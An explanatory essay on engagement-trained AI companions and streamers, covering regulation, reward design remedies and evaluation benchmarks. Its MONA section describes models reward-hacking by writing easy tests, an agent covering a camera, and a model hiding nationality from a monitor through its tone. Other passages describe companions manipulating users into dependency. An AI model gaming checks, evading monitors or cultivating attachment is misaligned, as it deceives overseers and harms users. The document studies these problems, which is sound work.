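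We can learn little about a model's training reward from even a damning chat. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model trained only on fiction has a horrifying conversation with one user in 100,000, and that training it on engagement doubles the rate. Among 20 million users, that is 200 such conversations without the engagement reward and 400 with it. A lawyer needs only one to sue, so a lawsuit would be almost certain either way. Detecting the doubling requires comparing the two rates, which lawsuits don't provide.

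The characters' replies still give some evidence of whether training on an engagement reward shaped them, because some replies suit that reward better than others. A character who asks a boy to be involved only with her could bring him back. Insulting a user and telling them to starve would presumably make most people close the app, though some would stay to argue. Kentucky's newly visible examples look more like hostile characters and failed filters than a learned way of keeping people. The clinging replies fit such training better, though role-play data or characters written by users could also explain them.

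The Belgian case is the most informative about rewards, even though it never reached a court, because Chai had published what it trained on. The Character.AI cases contain the most disturbing evidence of dependency, but almost nothing about the reward is public. Company documents could change this. If a lawsuit reaches discovery, each side must hand over relevant records, and a plaintiff could ask for the definition of the reward, the weight on each part of it, and the results of tests comparing versions. An email showing that a manager chose the clingier version because its retention was higher would be much stronger evidence about the reward than more transcripts.

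### Laws about warnings, age and crises

The first American laws on AI companions mainly require safeguards around the conversation. New York's law, in effect since 5 November 2025, requires a companion to remind people that they aren't talking to a human, both at the start and at least every three hours in a long session. It must also refer them to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day from a company that doesn't comply.

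California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It has similar rules on disclosure and crises, and adds some for users the company knows are minors. The company must remind these users every three hours to take a break, and must take steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

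A company could obey both laws and still train its model on session length. The reminders might shorten some sessions, but longer sessions would still produce a higher reward. Training with the reminders in place would reinforce whatever makes people continue after seeing them.

Earlier drafts of SB 243 went further, requiring companies to take reasonable steps to stop a companion from giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more engagement, use or responses. "Rewards" here meant treats for the user, like a slot machine's payouts, not the score used to train a model. But the part about encouraging engagement would have made it awkward to train on engagement, since such training aims to increase it. Legislators removed the clause before the final vote.

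Another California bill, AB 1064, addressed engagement optimization more directly. It would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain things, including "optimizing engagement in a manner that supersedes" the bill's safety requirements. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on the day he signed SB 243 because he thought its restrictions were so broad that they might amount to a total ban on minors using chatbots. His concern was reasonable, since hardly any company could promise that a language model would never do something on the list.

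### Rules that come closer to the reward

| Rule | Applies from | What it targets |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ban on harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 | Certain techniques and their effects |
| New York companion law | 5 November 2025 | Disclosure and crisis referral |
| California SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Disclosure, crisis referral and protections for minors |
| China's measures on human-like AI | 15 July 2026 | Design goals, long sessions and crises |
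| Washington HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | The above for crises and disclosure, plus clinging behaviour toward minors |

Washington State's law will require companies to take reasonable measures to stop companions from using "manipulative engagement techniques" on minors, such as acting lonely or guilty when a minor wants to leave. Several of the farewells in De Freitas's audit would count as such techniques. A company could keep an engagement reward under this law, but it would need a filter or a penalty strong enough to cancel what the companion learns from that reward. Connecticut has also passed rules on AI companions in SB 5.

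The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans exploiting weaknesses that come from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. The ban on manipulative techniques covers those whose objective or effect is to distort behaviour, so a company can't avoid it just by saying that nobody meant the model to manipulate anyone. The European Commission's guidelines mention that a model may learn manipulative techniques because they earn good ratings in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

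The word "significant" makes the rule hard to apply. A companion that gets a user to stay for another minute has probably not broken the law, even if it does this every night with a million people. A regulator would also have to show that the technique impaired the user's ability to decide, which is hard when the user says they enjoyed the chat.

European data protection law applies more directly to the training data. In 2025 Italy's regulator fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million for lacking a proper legal basis for using people's data and having no effective age checks. The regulator also opened an inquiry into how the company trained its model.

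In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules saying that providers of human-like AI must not make it a design goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction. The draft also called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use, an easy way to leave, and separate consent before a company trained on users' interactions. The final measures took effect on 15 July 2026.

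The Chinese rule bans certain goals and seems closest to a rule about rewards, but a company that trains on session length can say that its goal was entertainment and that dependency was an accident. The European ban has the opposite weakness, since it covers accidents but only when the harm is serious. To enforce the Chinese rule, an inspector would need to examine the reward and what the company knew about its effects.

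In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about their companion chatbots, including how they monetise engagement, develop characters, and test for harm before and after release. The Commission used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The orders require answers but do not limit training. A company could truthfully answer that it earns its money from subscriptions without revealing whether it had used renewals or minutes of use as a training reward.

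## Rewards and constraints meant to prevent these harms

A company can obey most of the new laws and still train on audience signals. The simplest remedy would be to replace those signals with paid raters' judgments, though raters may not know what amuses or comforts other people. Han and colleagues point out that raters follow researchers' guidelines and may not share ordinary users' priorities. For example, a rater with a checklist would probably mark as errors the random answers that Neuro-sama's fans find endearing.

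Human raters can still be useful, though. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of a chatbot that Meta optimised for social engagement on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Engagement grew over nine months, which the paper partly attributes to consistent guidelines for human annotators. Meta still had to test each version on live users to find out whether it worked, and one that had looked excellent beforehand turned out to be worse. Most proposals therefore keep some audience reward and try to make it safer.

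### Asking the audience

One option is to ask people whether they liked what they saw. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Kuaishou did this for short videos. Kuaishou put a small panel under some videos with the question "Are you satisfied with this video?", and viewers could tap "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain".

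Kuaishou showed the survey panel on about 0.5% of views, and people responded less than 2% of the time, which gave fewer than one answer per 10,000 views. Data on clicks and watch time was far more plentiful, so the researchers trained a separate part of the ranking model on the answers to keep that data from outweighing them. In a seven-day live test, satisfied answers rose by 0.5% to 0.9%, depending on the part of the platform, and dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7% to 1.1%. Watch time also rose by about 0.5%.

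So a company can survey people without losing its audience. But the test doesn't show that surveys prevent overuse, since people watched more, and someone who is satisfied at one in the morning may regret watching when they wake up. Oddly, the researchers also validated the survey by showing that its answers agreed with viewers' behaviour, even though it was meant to capture what behaviour misses.

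*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, five of which already used surveys about individual posts or videos. A small share of users produces most of the engagement, but a platform can survey users at random. An AI streamer's developer could do the same with viewers, to give a silent viewer as much influence as a big donor.

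Few people answer these questions, so platforms train models to predict what everyone else would have said. One platform put the typical correlation between predicted and real answers at about 0.2, which means the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation in the real ones. Answers also depend on how a question is worded. For example, people respond differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make people angry.

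#### Asking later

In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that chatbot companies should offer at least one mode trained for long-term well-being, and should follow up with volunteers days or weeks after a conversation. Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about mixed romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, but repeating it for weeks can delay an honest look at the situation.

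They suggest three ways to reward better answers. The one that needs the fewest resources is to score each reply for things that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty. The second, which needs more, is to train a model to predict from part of a conversation how it will turn out. The third, which needs the most, is to compare whole conversations by how people felt about them later. If the student with the exam at nine were asked the next day whether she was glad she stayed up, her answer could reverse the label based on watch time.

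This proposal is not backed by an experiment, and getting the answers would be hard. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) reports that very few users of a research news service engaged with its weekly surveys, even though the researchers kept them short. People who are losing sleep over a companion may be especially unlikely to fill one in.

Answers to questions about general well-being also seem to change too little to train on. According to Cunningham and colleagues, even large changes to a platform's ranking typically move such measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. A narrower question, such as whether someone regrets last night's chat, is more likely to show a difference between two versions of a character.

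Companies can predict long-term results instead of waiting for them. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, 2025) describes a recommender that updates its forecast of a delayed reward as evidence comes in. In a test on a service with hundreds of millions of users, this worked better than using short-term proxies or waiting for the full result.

Choosing what to predict is harder. *GenRec* (2026) describes how Netflix trains a recommender for "long-term member satisfaction", giving more weight to viewing that brings members back, leads them to explore more of the catalogue or is followed by sustained engagement. Pinterest rewards deeper sessions and interests that are new to the user, and *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports gains in engagement and retention. A person who depended on a companion app would score well on most of these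 measures, though perhaps not on exploration, since they might talk to only one character.

#### Letting people decide in advance

In the afternoon, the student could also tell the character to send her to bed at midnight, and the developer could reward the character for doing so. Her thoughtful self, in Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, would then make the decision before her impulsive self takes over.

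Few people use such controls unless they are on by default. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document on an option to hide like counts. Only 0.72% of people hid the counts when they had to opt in, but 35% kept them hidden when that was the default. Anderson and colleagues want their well-being mode to be opt-in, so it might reach few of the people who need it.

They also want users to be able to override it at any time. That addresses the objection that it is paternalistic, but it also means the student can switch it off at two in the morning. A company could delay the change until the next day, which would protect the decision she made in the afternoon but ignore what she wants in the moment.

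Controls that let people object to a post can help reduce outrage. Facebook trained a model to predict when users would click the X to dismiss a post. Using those predictions to rank posts made users 3.3% more likely to say posts were "worth your time" and cut viral inflammatory content by 8% to 10%. A similar button on a stream would let viewers lower the AI's score, which they can't do with donations.

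#### Capping what one person counts for

A cap limits how much one person's money or time can add to the reward. In the earlier example, an AI streamer has 1,000 viewers, twenty of whom are gameable and give $20 a night each. Suppose the developer counts at most $1 per viewer, and none of the other 980 gives more than $1.

| What counts as reward | Good replies to all | Harmful replies to all | Harmful replies to the twenty only |
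|---|---|---|---|
| Every dollar | $498 | $740 | $818 |
| At most $1 per viewer | $118 | $40 | $118 |

With the cap, harming everyone lowers the reward, and harming only the twenty doesn't raise it. But the cap doesn't penalize targeting them, and the AI could still gain by pushing a gameable viewer who gives 10 cents up to $1.

A cap on time would work similarly. If the developer counts at most one hour per viewer per day, the attached viewer who watches for an hour and a half adds no more than she did under the plain policy. The hook reduces the counted time by 0.2 hours on the first day, and later days never make up for the loss. But the hook could still lead someone who would normally watch for 20 minutes to watch for the full hour.

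Capping an AI entertainer's reward takes little work and requires no theory of what is good for people. Some platforms already limit how much reports and similar controls can affect ranking, because organised groups abuse them, but nobody seems to have published a test of a cap on an AI entertainer's reward. The company would still receive the money above the cap. If managers chose between versions of the character by total income, they would bring back the incentive that the cap removed from training.

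### Limiting what audience reward can buy

Meta's experiment combined hearts, helpfulness and safety in a weighted sum, where a large enough gain in one score can always offset a loss in another. Suppose a user says hello, and the model can answer with a friendly question (helpfulness 0.8, predicted hearts 0.2) or a loving farewell (helpfulness 0.4, predicted hearts 0.9). With equal weights, the farewell scores higher, 1.3 to 1.0.

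Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only if a reply is helpful enough, though they didn't test this. A minimum helpfulness of 0.6 would rule out the farewell, however many hearts it would get. A developer could also set a minimum for safety, which may matter more because Han and colleagues found that hearts generally aligned with helpfulness but conflicted with safety. Removing unsafe examples from the hearts data made little difference.

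A threshold blocks only the harmful replies that its judge detects. If the student can't sleep, an offer to quiz her for the exam might score 0.7 for helpfulness and advice to go to bed 0.8. Both pass, and training on watch time then favours the quiz. A companion's hint that it has one more thing to say would probably pass too, because it looks harmless in a single message. Training would also push replies toward whatever earns the most watch time while just clearing the threshold, much as models still learned harmful habits from borderline conversations in Williams and Carroll's filtering experiments.

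Developers can also limit how hard they optimise. The twelfth version of Meta's social chatbot won 70.7% of comparisons according to the company's reward model, yet engagement with real users got worse. Meta then decided to keep the win rate of later versions below 65%. This is a sensible guard against a reward model that mispredicts engagement, but it doesn't protect users when the model's predictions are accurate and the engaging reply is bad for them.

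### Charging for attachment

The attached viewer watches for 0.8 hours on the first day and 1.5 on every later day, compared with a steady hour under the plain policy. If each day counts 0.9 times as much as the day before, the plain policy is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 hours and the hook is worth 0.8 + 1.5 × 9 = 14.3. Now subtract a penalty c for each day on which the viewer is attached, starting with the second. The plain policy is better if

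14.3 − 9c < 10

which means that c must be above about 0.48 hours. The penalty never needs to exceed half an hour, however far ahead the learner looks, because an attached day brings in only half an hour more than an ordinary one.

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues tried a penalty of this general kind on their simulated users. They rewarded a recommender for engagement and for choosing items that users would have valued with their starting tastes and with the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations.

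| Tastes used to score the items | Long-run engagement only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tastes at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Starting tastes | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The penalty reduced engagement by 30%, but most of the lost engagement had come from pushing users' tastes to one spot. The penalised recommender scored only about 8% lower than the ordinary short-sighted one, which scored 5.71.

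Those results assume that the researchers know exactly how users' tastes change. When they estimated tastes from behaviour instead, penalised training still worked well, but the unpenalised recommender looked much less harmful than it was. Judged by users' starting tastes, its items had an estimated value of 1.28, but their true value was −0.08. The estimates still ranked the recommenders correctly.

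#### Who could measure it?

A company can't tell from the viewer's hours whether she is attached. She might watch for an hour and a half a day because she can't stop or because the show got better. The company could have a model look for signs of attachment in her messages, but the model would make mistakes. Suppose it flags 80% of attached days and 20% of ordinary ones. The penalty then has to rise from 0.48 to about 0.8 hours per flagged day, and the developer also penalizes the character for fans who are merely enthusiastic.

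Questionnaires like those in the month-long chatbot trials measure attachment more directly. Few viewers would answer them every week, but a company could pay a random sample of viewers to do so and give different groups different versions of the character. It could then reduce each version's reward according to the average attachment it causes, even without knowing which viewers are attached. This would be slow, and an average could hide serious harm to a few people. Someone would also have to decide how much attachment is too much, since penalising all of it would discourage the character from being good company.

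#### Ignoring what goes through the viewer

A developer could also leave the effects of attachment out of the reward instead of penalizing it. Farquhar and colleagues developed this approach in their 2022 paper on path-specific objectives. The developer marks part of the world, such as a user's preferences, as "delicate" and rewards the system as if that part had developed normally. For the attached viewer, the developer would count every later day as one hour, because that is what she would have watched if she hadn't become attached. The hook is then worth 0.8 + 9 = 9.8 hours, which is less than the plain policy's 10.

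In their example, an agent wants to get an ice cream before it melts, but a person blocks the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. The path-specific agent gets no extra reward for pushing, so it takes the long way round. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path, so it can respond to changes without having a reason to cause them.

The method needs an estimate of what the viewer would have done otherwise. Over more than one step, experiments alone can't provide this estimate, so the developer needs further assumptions or a simulation. When the researchers tried three versions of the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, users' interests still drifted, but more slowly. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw.

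### Short-sighted training with an overseer

A system trained to maximize only today's reward has no incentive to hook viewers for tomorrow, but it also has none to build up a story over a week, which viewers may love. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes training on immediate reward plus an overseer's approval. The overseer judges whether an action looks useful for the future, so the system can still learn to plan, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

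In one experiment with MONA, a language model wrote tests for a piece of code and then wrote the code. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests so easy that bad code could pass. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the code did better on proper tests. In a simple grid game, an agent was supposed to push one block into a hole. A planner with a long enough horizon used a second block to cover the camera that would have ended the game and then scored twice, while the short-sighted agent did neither.

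Another experiment is a warning for anyone who wants to penalise attachment with a detector. A model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decide on them. Ordinary training taught it to pass the nationality on through its tone, by describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. The monitor missed this. (The monitor's penalty probably wasn't what drove the model to it, because the model behaved in much the same way when the researchers accidentally rewarded it for mentioning nationality.)

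With a one-day horizon, the AI streamer's hook scores 0.8 hours and the plain policy scores 1 hour. An overseer who valued the cliffhanger at more than 0.2 hours would reverse that ranking, and many television producers would value it that highly. The method's result therefore depends on what the human overseer thinks a good show is.

The overseer's approval must also not depend on what actually happens next. When the researchers based approval on the simulated outcome of each rewritten application, the model went back to passing on the nationality. A model that predicts hours of use over the next 30 days would also break this rule, because it learns from outcomes.

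MONA would do little to prevent the best-documented harms so far. Its inventors say it can't stop a model from flattering the user within a single reply, and Meta's and Chai's training already looked only a short way ahead. The inventors don't recommend it for current systems, partly because it rules out good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. It would be more relevant to a company that wanted to train a companion on long-term rewards like those Netflix and Pinterest use.

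### Testing how a companion responds

Testing is still necessary even with these remedies. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) measured whether chatbots encourage users who treat them as a friend or partner. A language model played four adults, including a computer science student and a recently widowed engineer. Each began with an ordinary request. Over up to 12 turns, the simulated user then treated the chatbot as human, grew attached to it, relied on it for decisions, or did all three, while a control group did none of these.

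The researchers ran 800 conversations with eight models that were free to use in April 2026. Two other models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, scored every reply from 0 (keeps a boundary) through 1 (neutral) to 3 (actively encourages the behaviour). Across all conversations, Claude Sonnet 4's scores averaged 0.14 and 0.26 for the two Claude models, 0.39 and 0.40 for OpenAI's, 0.80 and 0.82 for Google's, and 0.82 and 0.99 for xAI's. These averages are all below neutral, but they include the control conversations. When users escalated in all three ways, both Grok models and Gemini 3 Flash averaged above 1.5 by the twelfth turn, while the Claude models stayed below 0.5.

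The ranking is more reliable than the scores. GPT-5.2 ranked the models in almost the same order as Claude Sonnet 4, which also played the users and might have favoured its own family. The two judges disagreed much more about whether escalation made a model worse. They reached different verdicts on 10 of 24 planned comparisons, and in 7 of those they disagreed about the direction of the effect, mainly because Claude gave a score of 0 to 52% of replies and GPT-5.2 to only 9%. No humans scored the replies, so it isn't clear which judge was more accurate.

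Models from the same company scored more alike than models of similar size from different companies. Singh and colleagues conclude that training after the initial stage probably matters more than size. This is plausible, but the companies also differ in their data and instructions, so the test can't isolate the effect of reward.

Longer tests seem worthwhile. In a 36-turn trial run, a Grok model called the user "my beloved". Singh and colleagues also cite AnthroBench, an earlier test of 14 humanlike behaviours in five-turn chats. For nine of these behaviours, at least half of the instances first appeared after the opening turn, so a single-message test would miss many of them.

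CoMPASS covers general assistants and measures only how they respond to a user who pushes. It doesn't test whether a companion would start a romance or try to stop a user from leaving. A developer could still use it to compare a model before and after training on audience reward, and also count how often the model tries to keep users from saying goodbye. A good score wouldn't rule out harm to a few gameable users.

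### Publishing the reward

Outsiders could interpret such tests better if they knew what the company had rewarded. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that the developer updates for as long as the system is in use. It records what the system optimises, why the designers chose that, what they expect to happen, and what evidence would prove them wrong. The better-known model card describes a model at one point in time, so it can miss changes caused by users' reactions and repeated retraining.

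An entry for an AI streamer might say that the reward is minutes watched, up to an hour a day, and that the developer assumes people stay because they enjoy the stream. It could add that the developer will drop this reward if more than a certain share of viewers regret staying. Gilbert and colleagues want such reports to cover any system that a company repeatedly updates on feedback, so a company that only picks versions by retention would have to disclose that too. Companies would write the reports themselves, though, and outsiders would need access to the training records to check them.

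Companies already make shorter statements about their goals. Meta describes its social chatbot as optimised for engagement. OpenAI's August 2025 statement that it doesn't judge ChatGPT by time spent is more reassuring but incomplete. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four places where a company can have an objective: its overall targets, the yearly goals of its teams, the tests that decide whether to launch a change, and the formula inside the algorithm. A statement about one of these needn't hold for the others, so a useful disclosure would cover all four. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI rewarded thumbs-up ratings in training but compared usage when it tried out new versions.

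### Would a restrained entertainer lose its audience?

The commercial objection is that if one AI streamer tells viewers to go to bed, they will switch to another that doesn't. Research on social media gives this some support. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed. Over three months, their time fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Several platforms also reported that people with such feeds were less likely to keep using the service, even after years. However, a chronological feed is a crude restraint, because it also stops showing people things they would be glad to see.

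One counterargument is that people eventually get tired of being manipulated. Facebook removed some of its quality rules, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube recommended fewer "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Chai's results are consistent with this, since the label that lengthened chats most did least for retention.

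These cases show that a company can gain from restraint if it waits long enough, and that a two-week test can lead it to the wrong decision. But they mostly involve content that eventually annoys people. In De Freitas's experiment, a hint that there was one more thing to say bothered people no more than a plain goodbye did. Someone who can't stop using a companion also keeps coming back, so retention gives a company little reason to prevent dependency.

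The cost of restraint depends on how the company makes money. An AI streamer funded by donations could lose much of its income if it stopped encouraging its biggest donors. A companion app with a flat subscription could stop rewarding its model for a user's fifth hour in a day and lose little money, as long as the user still renewed.
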